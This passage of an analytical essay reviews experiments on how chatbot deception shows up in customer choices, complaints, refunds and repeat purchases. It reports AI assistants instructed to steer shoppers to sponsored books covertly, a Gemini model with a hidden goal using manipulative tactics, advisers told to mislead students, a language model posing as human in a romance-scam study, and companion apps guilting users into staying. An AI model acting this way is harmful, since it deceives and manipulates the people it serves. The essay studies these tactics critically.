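### Adverts and crowdfunding

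In advertising, disclosing the use of AI has raised responses as well as lowered them. For *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng placed adverts for a new shampoo on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, in June and July 2023. Company employees wrote some of the adverts, ChatGPT wrote others, and employees and ChatGPT wrote the rest together. Some posts began with a line stating that ChatGPT had written the text, alone or with humans. About 48,000 people saw each post.

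Without a label saying who wrote them, all three kinds of advert did about equally well. Labelling an advert as written by ChatGPT raised responses by 48.1% compared with the same text unlabelled, and labelling it as a joint effort raised them by 30.6%. The comparison uses only 82 labelled posts, because Weibo banned such labels a few days into the experiment.

Most of the extra responses were clicks to read the rest of the post, not likes, and the researchers conclude that the label mainly attracted attention. ChatGPT was a novelty in the summer of 2023, and many people were presumably curious about what it had written about shampoo. The published responses don't show whether they bought any, because they combine clicks on the purchase link with all other clicks and don't include sales.

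He and colleagues also had 1,055 people score the adverts in a survey, where attention was less of an issue because participants were paid to read. Labels raised scores there too, by 2.96% for ChatGPT and 5.26% for joint efforts. But a label saying a human wrote the text raised its score by 4.17%, more than the ChatGPT label did. People may like being told who wrote something. An experiment that compares an AI label only with no label can't detect this, which is a good reason to include a human label as well. Lee did so in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, in a field experiment on review summaries for cars.

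A more recent field test found the opposite effect. Anindya Ghose and three colleagues compared adverts with pictures made by human experts, by experts and then modified by AI, or by AI alone, according to NYU Stern. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that adverts disclosing the use of AI had a click-through rate about 31.5% lower than unlabelled human adverts. These adverts differed in both the label and who made the picture. However, the researchers also found that people rated identical pictures lower when they knew that AI had made them, so the label probably accounts for at least some of the difference.

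MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third* reports how the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, has responded to the 31.5% drop. The Bureau accepts that advertisers should lose clicks to labels where the use of AI could mislead consumers, but argues that labels elsewhere penalise advertisers without protecting anyone. It has an obvious interest in fewer labels, but its distinction is sound. An AI-generated picture of a hotel room that doesn't exist misleads customers about what they are buying, while an AI-generated sunset behind a bottle of shampoo doesn't, even though a label might reduce clicks on both ads by the same share.

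AI-generated adverts that people took for human-made got more clicks than either human-made adverts or obviously artificial ones, according to a Technical University of Munich summary of research covering more than 16 billion ad impressions. To make the comparison fair, the research paper, *AI in disguise*, matched adverts that the same advertiser had created on the same day, in the same campaign, for the same product. But a picture that looks human-made may just be a better picture, so the extra clicks don't show that viewers cared, or even thought, about who had made it.

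In August 2023, Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where people pledge money to projects that don't exist yet, began requiring creators to state how they used AI. *How to Disclose?* compares projects that used AI with other projects, before and after the change. The amount raised by AI projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others, and the number of backers fell by 23.9%. These figures imply that the average pledge per backer also fell by about a fifth, which counting backers alone would not have shown.

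Projects lost less when the disclosure was detailed and seemed authentic, and more when its tone was very upbeat or AI had done more of the work. In follow-up experiments, upbeat wording made people more suspicious that the creator was exaggerating the role of AI. So two creators who had used AI in the same way, and whose backers had been equally unaware of it, could have had quite different disclosure effects because they worded their disclosures differently.

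### An effect that changes sign

Here are the main results side by side. None of the experiments is a repeat of another, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What people were offered | What the researchers counted | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines vs. Humans* | Loan renewal by phone | Purchases | −79.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Freight work by phone | Willingness to take the load | No detectable change |
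| *How to Disclose?* | Crowdfunding projects | Money raised | −39.8% |
| He and colleagues | Shampoo, in social media posts | Clicks and other responses | +48.1% |
| The Decoder | Products, in adverts with pictures | Click-through rate | −31.5% |

No single factor, such as a friendlier attitude to AI in China, explains why the effect of disclosure varied. The freight and shampoo experiments both took place in China, but disclosure put off truck drivers and attracted Weibo users. Timing doesn't explain the differences either, since the shampoo adverts and the Kickstarter rule date from the same summer. The two advertising studies got opposite results even though both counted mostly clicks. The effect most likely depends on a combination of things, including what people are being asked to do and what they expect AI to be good at.

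Small differences in context matter even within one kind of call. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five field experiments with 123,946 calls by chatbots and found no voice that worked best everywhere. The effects of tone and phrasing varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or rank of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend. They didn't study disclosure, but its effect on a sales call probably varies between customers too.

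The disclosure effect is therefore of limited use as a measure of deception. It would give the unlabelled ChatGPT adverts a negative score, like the unlabelled restaurant listings on Zomato, even though many readers may have assumed that a human wrote the text.

A figure from one experiment can't be applied to another company. A regulator couldn't, for example, estimate a dating site's gain from its bots by multiplying its revenue by 79.7%. The disclosure effect does answer a narrower question, whether hiding the use of a bot changed what these customers did at the time. The effect changes sign between shampoo and loans, which would be a problem for ranking chatbots by deceptiveness but isn't one for this narrower question.

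### Language models that sell

The bot in the 2019 experiment followed a script, and the sales calls took place before companies had language models that could hold an open-ended conversation. A modern bot might lose fewer customers when they are told it is a bot, because it can answer their questions and more people are used to talking to AI. It might also lose more, if people have learned to associate AI with confident mistakes.

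Recent field experiments with language models mostly don't measure how customers' beliefs about the machine affect their behavior. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports on several uses of AI by a large online retailer. One of them, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no such service. Across the retailer's uses of AI, the gains came mainly from more people buying, not from larger orders. Because the chatbot was compared with no service, the increase includes the effect of everything useful it did, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of what customers believed about it.

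The closest thing to an update is *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which tested an agent whose greeting told visitors that it was an AI shopping assistant. The agent, Javo, is a language model that Tannenbaum's company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The study ran on 100 websites between May and September 2026. On the 20 sites where human staff also answered chats, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a human.

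The study had no undisclosed version of Javo, so it doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. Its results do make an effect as large as 79.7% very hard to believe in this setting. If disclosure had reduced Javo's sales by that much, an undisclosed Javo would have had to convert about 55% of the people it chatted with, roughly five times the human staff's rate. The main gap in this argument is that people who dislike bots may never have opened the chat, and the 11.26% conversion rate leaves them out. Shoppers who type a question into a chat box are also in a different mood from people who answer an unexpected sales call.

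Tannenbaum also compared Javo with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same interface, greeting and catalogue access. Javo converted 21.6% more of the visitors who chatted. Auditors who didn't know which agent they were reading found claims unsupported by the site's data in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of the other agent's. Some of these were presumably plain errors, and both rates are too low to have much effect on sales. Still, using revenue to measure deception would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

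Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment in which a language model would phone 8,000 customers of a technology company to arrange appointments. Half would also hear why an AI was making the call, for instance because it could offer an earlier appointment. The experiment could show whether a good explanation reduces the number of people put off by a bot, but it too leaves out the group that matters most for measuring deception, customers who don't know they are talking to an AI.

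None of these experiments repeats the 2019 design with a language model that tells some customers that it is an AI and doesn't tell others. Such a test would raise the question of customers' consent, and disclosure laws now make it harder to run. California has had a bot disclosure law since 2019, and the EU's transparency rules for AI systems that interact with people have applied since 2 August 2026.

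## Experiments that record both what people chose and what they noticed

Companies rarely ask customers whether a chatbot misled them, but researchers running online experiments can ask participants after they choose. Each participant then provides both a choice and a judgement, so we can check whether the two measures agree.

In the book-choice experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, what people chose and what they noticed gave conflicting evidence. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick one book, to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with a shopping assistant that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality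 or the reader's taste. Without any influence, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

There were five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** sponsored books came first in the results, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** the assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Active persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to talk people into the sponsored books.
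- **Persuasion with a label:** the assistant had the same instructions, but a warning told people that it would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

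| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

A low detection score means little unless people's choices also changed, because people can't notice steering that has no visible effect. Search would rank as the most deceptive version if we judged deception by how little people noticed, but it hardly influenced anyone, since its 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from 20%.

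The choices have the opposite problem. The labelled version ranked second in sales of sponsored books, well above concealed persuasion, even though it was the only version that told people the truth. A regulator who relied on that ranking would act against the labelled shop before the one that concealed its persuasion.

Concealment also reduced sales. Active persuasion raised sponsored choices by 38.8 percentage points over search, while concealed persuasion raised them by only 18.3. A shop that cared only about this month's sales would let the assistant persuade openly, but one that worried about complaints might accept fewer sales so that fewer customers noticed the persuasion.

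Much of the persuasion didn't involve false statements. The two tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them without enthusiasm. Plausible claims that the catalogue didn't support, such as claims about what critics thought, were 43 points more common for sponsored books than for the others, while outright false praise was only 3 points more common. The 61.2% therefore reflects a mixture of salesmanship, exaggeration and not disclosing the motive, which the experiment didn't vary separately.

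### How much of the effect the label removed

We estimate that the label and warning together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, or about 15% of the 38.8 points that active persuasion had added over search. The standard error is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.2. The researchers' own interval, which allows for the ten comparisons they made, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

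So the label may have had no effect. Even a fall of 12.6 points would be only a third of the gain, so the missing label can't explain most of the assistant's effect. One weakness is that the researchers tested active persuasion in January 2026 and the labelled version in February, as separate studies, so people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. They recruited people the same way both times, and I doubt the gap of a few weeks mattered much.

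However, we can't infer what people knew from whether they were given a label. Everyone in the labelled version received a warning, but only 39.9% said they had noticed any bias. The others may have ignored the warning, or they may have read it and not thought of a sponsored recommendation as bias.

If they ignored it, the true effect of knowing could be much larger than 5.7 points. The label raised the share of people who noticed bias by 17.6 points. Dividing 5.7 by 0.176 suggests that noticing made a person about 32 points less likely to make a sponsored choice. Under active persuasion, 77.7% of people noticed nothing. If they had all reacted the same way, knowing about the steering would have cut sponsored choices by about 25 points, roughly two-thirds of the gain from persuasion. I wouldn't rely on that estimate, because the label's true effect may be zero. But a weak label's small effect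 doesn't prove that the truth is unimportant to customers.

If people did take in the notice, they followed the assistant's advice knowing that it had an interest in the sale, and 5.7 points is about right. The assistant may also have weakened the label's effect, since it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Zomato's diners seem to have taken paid restaurant listings as a sign of quality too.

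### Disclosing the motive

A fuller disclosure can have a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the instruction to hide its aim. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

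| Notice | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of people said they had been talking to an AI. The deceived share was therefore close to zero, and any effect of the AI label would have had to come from u, the effect of a notice on people who hold no false belief. After statistical adjustment, that effect was 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

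This supports setting u to zero in the disclosure formula. However, the participants had agreed to take part and had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. A notice might still drive away customers who are free to close the window.

The notice cut the bot's influence in half. This suggests that much of that influence depended on people not knowing what the bot was trying to do, which would be deception about motive. But the notice combined three pieces of information, and people who learn that a bot has orders to hide its aim may discount even its accurate facts. People in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, although they weren't significantly angrier. If some of them overcorrected, the drop is larger than the influence the bot had gained by hiding its motive.

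Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions rather than purchases, so we can't compare their result directly with the 5.7 points in the bookshop. Still, people probably learn much less from a "Sponsored" label than they would from seeing the seller's instructions.

### The book or a dollar

Choosing a free book takes little commitment, so *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* then offered people $1 in place of the book they had chosen. The offer was $1 because almost everyone in a pilot study had accepted $2. The books cost $7.40 on average, but only 30% to 39% of people kept theirs, depending on the version, and no two versions differed significantly.

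Most of the choices in the first table were therefore for books that people would swap for a dollar. A shop that charged full price would presumably sell far fewer of them.

The assistant also changed which book people picked much more than it changed how many wanted one. Under active persuasion, 37.6% kept their book, compared with 33.1% under search, a gap that chance could explain. A shop that earns a commission on sponsored titles would profit from this steering, but its total number of sales might hardly change, so anyone looking for deception in total revenue could miss it.

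The researchers then told everyone about the sponsored books and let them decide again, which makes this a test of choice after debriefing. Here is how the share who kept their book changed:

| Version | Before debriefing | After debriefing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
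| Persuasion with a label | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

Under active persuasion, about 152 of the 404 people kept their book. After the debriefing, 26 of them, or about one in six, took the dollar instead, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. This suggests, but does not establish, that the false belief was why those 26 people had first kept their books.

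The labelled version makes that doubtful. People who saw it had already heard that the assistant would promote some books and had seen which ones, so the debriefing had less to correct. Yet their keep rate fell by almost exactly as much. They may have missed the label, as the low share who noticed bias also suggests, or they may have been annoyed to learn that they had been in a study of manipulation.

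The drop under active persuasion is about 4 points after subtracting the search group's 1.2 points, a rough allowance for people who would have switched anyway. That is small compared with the 38.8 points by which the assistant had raised sponsored choices. The 4 points aren't a share of the 38.8, though, because the larger figure is based on everyone's choice of book and the smaller one only on decisions about whether to keep a book, including decisions by people who had picked an unsponsored one.

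The researchers couldn't deliver the e-books and paid people the price of their book instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so everyone believed the book was real when they chose.

### A week with an undisclosed machine

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers befriend strangers over weeks or months and then steer them into fake investments. Twenty-two volunteers texted with two partners for seven days. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was a language model.

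On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. This stood in for sending money, because a real fraud would have been unethical. The machine got 46% of volunteers to install its app, and the human got 18%.

With 22 people, those percentages correspond to about 10 who installed the app for the machine and 4 who did for the human. Another 10 people enrolled but dropped out before the end, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but whether it is depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. A standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of 0.03 if all 4 who said yes to the human also said yes to the machine, and 0.18 if none of them did. Only the first would usually count as significant.

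The requests weren't equivalent either. The machine recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game, each with a different story, and some people have more use for a productivity app. Both partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers may have seen the request as one more task.

The volunteers thought both partners were human, so even a solid difference in what they did for each wouldn't be a disclosure effect. The machine probably did better because it was better company. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". They also gave it significantly higher trust scores, which are stronger evidence than the app installs. But nobody texted with the same machine knowing what it was, so we can't say how many of the 10 or so would have refused if they had known.

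At the end of the week, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Of the 22 volunteers, 20 answered correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. During the week, a few had wondered whether the machine was human, but nearly all of them had decided that it was.

Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, meaning that oddities the volunteers had excused at the time looked like obvious signs once they knew a machine was involved. The researchers didn't test this. It may simply be much easier to work out which of two partners is the machine than to suspect, unprompted, that either of them is. The volunteers had a week of messages from each partner, but nobody had given them a reason to compare the two until they learned that one was a machine.

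That final question is the one that judges answer in a three-party Turing-style test. By that measure, the machine won only 2 of 22 games, far below the 73% that GPT-4.5 achieved in five-minute chats, which would make it a poor impostor. Yet by then roughly 10 of the same 22 people had installed an app because it asked them to. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a machine can fail the test and still persuade people who haven't thought to question whether it is human. Asking half of the volunteers, before revealing anything, how likely each partner was to be human would have shown how much they already suspected.

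### False reports of noticing

People also report noticing things that weren't there. In the experiment on government policies, 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards, but 29.5% of the people who saw no label also reported seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr don't establish why. Perhaps these people could tell that they were chatting with an AI and assumed that a label had said so.

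An experiment that uses a survey to find out how many customers read a notice can overcount them, because some customers who missed it will say they saw it. Suppose that 40% of customers say they saw the notice, and that 29.5% of those who missed it would say so too. The share who really saw it is then about 15%, because (40 − 29.5) ÷ (100 − 29.5) is 0.15. A company could still cite the 40% as proof that its disclosure worked.

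The bookshop had a similar problem. Of the people who used the search page, 11.7% reported some bias, but only about 24% of the books they named were sponsored, barely above the 20% expected from random naming. Under active persuasion, 80% of the books named by people who noticed bias were sponsored. Asking people what they noticed, as well as whether they noticed anything, therefore helps show how much of their answer is guesswork.

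### Manipulation with money at stake

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers ran a much larger set of experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the financial task, 3,309 of them divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US version, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then read cards with arguments that favoured one fund. Others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these chats, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other half.

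Everyone then divided the money again. Once people could no longer change this second decision, the researchers offered them a bonus of $1 in the US or £1 in the UK, which they could keep or invest in the mix of funds they had just chosen. They were told that a replay of past markets would double the invested money, return it unchanged or halve it. The replay was fictional, as they learned at the end, and even on the stated terms a US participant could lose no more than 50 cents.

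| What people saw | Switched to the promoted fund | Invested some or all of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 35% | 52% |
| Model told not to deceive | 62% | 60% |
| Model told to manipulate | 65% | 62% |

The first column of results covers only people who initially favoured the other fund. In both columns, the two versions of the model did significantly better than the cards but did not differ significantly from each other. The payments therefore don't distinguish the version told to manipulate from the version told not to deceive, although both were hiding their goal.

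Investing the bonus doesn't show that someone took the model's advice, either. The money went into whatever mix the person had chosen, so someone who ignored the model and stayed with the safe fund could also invest the dollar. The decision better measures people's confidence in their own plans. The bet was also attractive, since a dollar would return $1.17 on average if the three results were equally likely, and more than half of the card readers took it.

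Payments can also fail to show a change of mind. In the public policy task, 46% of people who initially opposed the model's position came to support it after chatting with the model instructed not to deceive, compared with 31% of those who read cards. But the share who donated some of their bonus to a related cause did not differ significantly, at 15% in the chat group and 12% in the card group.

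The researchers also counted how often the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the public policy task, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate people and 8.8% of replies from the model without that instruction, but people's beliefs and actions changed about equally often with both. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because people found them off-putting or because the model used them on people who were already resisting. How often a model tries to manipulate people therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds, so scoring its tactics can't replace measuring what people do.

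That count is rough. Another AI model did the counting, and it classified 95% of a set of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include hard cases. The researchers also counted tactics only in the public policy task. The model told to manipulate did have one advantage in the financial task, where it more often strengthened a preference that someone already had (49% against 42%).

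People in these chats noticed little of the difference. They rated how far they agreed that the chatbot had been balanced and objective, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the public policy task, the model told not to deceive averaged 3.7 and the model told to manipulate averaged 3.5, although the second used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. Both averages are above the midpoint, so people leaned towards calling a one-sided adviser balanced.

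### Following an adviser known to be wrong

People can also notice a problem and still go along with the machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with quiz answers instead of money. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, learning the correct answer after each discussion. The adviser argued for the correct answer in all of the first four discussions for some students, in two of them for others, and in none for the rest.

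In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer. Here is how often it won the student over, with two of the ratings that students gave it afterwards on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Adviser's record so far | Students persuaded | Reliability | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
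| Wrong every time | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The students clearly noticed which advisers were bad and trusted them less, but most students with the worst adviser still took its advice on the fifth question. That adviser had kept much of its influence, although the students' ratings alone would suggest otherwise.

For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues picked one that each student had been unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance. The adviser's real influence was therefore smaller than the 61% suggests, though still statistically significant. The students also gave their ratings after learning the answer to the fifth question, so they may have trusted the adviser a little more when they accepted its advice than when they rated it.

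Without feedback, people didn't learn to resist bad advice. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Most customers are closer to this situation. A person who takes a chatbot's advice on a pension may not find out for twenty years whether it was good, and until then he will keep paying as a satisfied customer would.

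Even students who knew their adviser was usually wrong couldn't tell why. Jones and colleagues asked them how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Students with the worst adviser rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The second was correct, since the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answers. A customer who complains about a chatbot's bad advice often won't know whether it deceived him or made a mistake.

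## Complaints, refunds and retention as evidence

A deceived customer complains only if he finds out, minds enough to act and knows where to report it. Most people drop out along the way, so the number of complaints depends on much more than the number of people a system deceived. Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People it deceives | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of them who find out | 10% | 80% |
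| Share of those who complain | 5% | 5% |
| Complaints | 5 | 8 |

A system that deceives five times as many people as another can still get fewer complaints if its deception is harder to discover, and deception that nobody discovers would get none. Training a chatbot to minimise complaints might therefore make its lies harder to detect.

We could estimate how many people were deceived from the number of complaints if we knew what share of deceived people find out and what share of those complain. A survey can estimate how many people complain after finding out. The share who find out is much harder to estimate, because people who haven't discovered a deception can't tell an interviewer about it.

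Some complaints are also mistaken. If system A has a million customers and one in 100,000 complains about a lie it never told, it gets 10 mistaken complaints, twice as many as the genuine ones.

### How many victims complain

Researchers usually have a list of complaints but no list of victims. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, had both for nine fraud cases. An economist at the FTC, he took the victims from the companies' own customer databases and the complaints from Consumer Sentinel, which pools reports from government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus. Here are six of the nine cases:

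| Case | Type of business | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | Withheld | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–$90 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 | $30–$40 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 |
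| PHLG | Money transfers for imposter scams | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | $500 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunities | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

The complaint rate in the MoneyNow case was about 400 times the rate in Case B. People complain much more when they lose thousands of dollars than when they lose tens, but the size of the loss doesn't explain all the differences in complaints. SimplePure had more than twice as many victims as WinFixer and a higher average loss, yet it received fewer complaints, the same reversal as in the example of systems A and B. One possible reason is that buyers can't easily tell whether a supplement works.

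"Victims" here means customers affected by the conduct in each case. Some of SimplePure's may have been content with what they bought, so the complaint rate among people who held a false belief could be higher than 0.95 per 1,000. However, Raval needed at least 150 complaints per company for his statistics, so a fraud that hardly anyone noticed could not have been among the nine.

Raval also compared zip codes. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, he estimated that there were 61% fewer complaints per victim in an area where all the residents were black than in one where none were. For Hispanic residents, the figure was 43%. The gaps remained in cases where victims had lost thousands of dollars and would almost certainly have known it, so ignorance of the fraud is unlikely to be the main reason. He found limited evidence that lower trust in other people played a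 part, but survey data did not show lower trust in government among black and Hispanic Americans.

If one chatbot gets fewer complaints than another, it may be because its users complain less. Raval's remedy is to give more weight to complaints from areas that under-report, about double for majority-black areas. This can correct for differences between communities, but it can't make up for the missing complaints about a deception that nobody has discovered.

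Surveys can also reach victims who never contacted an agency. Anderson (2021) used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. About 30% had complained to the seller or manufacturer, about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service, and only 4.8% to a Better Business Bureau or a government agency. Companies therefore probably hold far more complaints than any regulator does.

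Victims complained most about frauds that are easy to notice. Of those billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived. Fewer than 20% complained after buying a fraudulent computer repair, which a customer may never realise was unnecessary. A chatbot that passes as human is more like the computer repair, because the customer does get a conversation and may never realise it was with a machine.

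The number of complaints also depends on how easy the complaint form is to complete. The FTC redesigned its fraud-reporting website to make complaining easier. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2025) compared the periods just before and after the change and found that complaints rose by 28%, mainly because more people finished the form. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that fraud had increased.

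### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first in its series to count complaints related to AI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them, about 2%, as AI-related, and these accounted for $893 million of the losses.

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, so the label depends heavily on what victims suspect. A grandmother who sends money after hearing a cloned voice, but thinks a human mimic made the call, has no reason to mention AI. Someone else may blame AI for an email that a person wrote. The label could also cover a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up $659 million of the $893 million in reported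 losses, so such schemes could account for a large share, but the FBI doesn't count them separately.

Figures for AI-related investment scams are uncertain. Victims reported losing $632 million to investment scams linked to AI, out of more than $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap alone can't establish it, because criminals may have carried out many of the other scams without AI. The FBI's report also describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run cryptocurrency investment scams.

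Several organisations have tried to account for losses that victims never report. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that fraud cost US consumers up to $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the roughly $12 billion they reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025 and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, both about 7.1 times the FBI's figures.

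Using the same multiplier for AI-related fraud assumes that its victims report as often as other victims do. Multiplying the labelled complaints by seven also doesn't correct for victims who complained but didn't mention AI.

### Refunds and disputed charges

Asking for a refund usually takes more effort than leaving a bad review. The customer has to find the receipt, argue with the company and often give up the product. Disputing a card charge is a more serious step, because the customer has to tell their bank that the company shouldn't have the money. People are less likely to do this over a small annoyance, so disputed charges are stronger evidence of a problem than the same number of angry comments.

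However, a customer who simply regrets a purchase also has a financial reason to ask for a refund, and "the chatbot misled me" is a better argument than "I changed my mind". The reason he gives therefore matters as much as the request. According to Morris, one Ashley Madison customer demanded a refund specifically because he had discovered that the women writing to him were bots. This is about as clear as an individual complaint can be, since we know both what he falsely believed and what he did when he learned the truth.

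Many people in his position would have kept quiet. The company had warned that it would mail records to his home, but embarrassment can stop a customer from complaining even without such a warning. Raval quotes an FTC report to Congress in which the agency said that people are generally reluctant to report fraud, partly because they are embarrassed. We should therefore expect fewer disputes from people who thought a chatbot loved them than from people who thought it was a knowledgeable shop assistant, even if both groups lost the same amount.

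Refund data can miss slow deceptions. In the cryptocurrency scams that the FBI describes, criminals show victims fake profits, and the victims run into trouble only when they try to withdraw their money. By then, someone who paid by card may have missed the deadline for a dispute. Card disputes would also miss much of the money lost to fraud, because many victims don't pay by card. Credit cards were the payment method that people named most often in fraud reports to the FTC in 2025, but the largest total losses were through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency.

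A company that refuses every refund request has a refund rate of zero, so researchers should count the requests instead, including those from customers who gave up when the company didn't answer.

### Repeat purchases

If complaints are too rare to rely on, a company may point to repeat customers instead. In August 2015, Ashley Madison's owner was trying to rebut reports that few real women used the site. According to *Ashley Madison and women* (Reisinger, 2015), the company announced that 70% of its revenue came from members making "repeat purchases" and said this proved it had "happy customers".

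The percentage doesn't show that most customers came back. Suppose 100 men each spend $30, and 10 of them later spend another $700 each. Repeat purchases then bring in $7,000 of the $10,000 total, or 70%, although 90 of the men never returned.

Even the men who returned may not have been happy. A man who writes to a bot and gets a disappointing answer, or none, can easily conclude that this particular woman wasn't interested. If another message arrives the next day, he may buy more credits to answer it, and that repeat purchase would show that the deception is still working.

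Some of the 70% surely came from men who had met someone and wanted to meet someone else. To find out how much, the company would have had to compare how often men paid again if their first purchase led to contact with a real woman and if they had heard only from bots. Publishing a high rate for the second group would have embarrassed the company.

### Chatbots that make it hard to leave

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extra purchases, so they benefit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats per app, each ending in a farewell, and recorded the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on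 PolyBuzz. The sixth, a mental wellness app called Flourish, had no such replies.

The researchers then tested whether the pressure worked. They had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. One group got a polite goodbye. The other groups each got one of five manipulative replies, ranging from a hint that the chatbot had something left to say to a line in which it grabbed the user by the arm.

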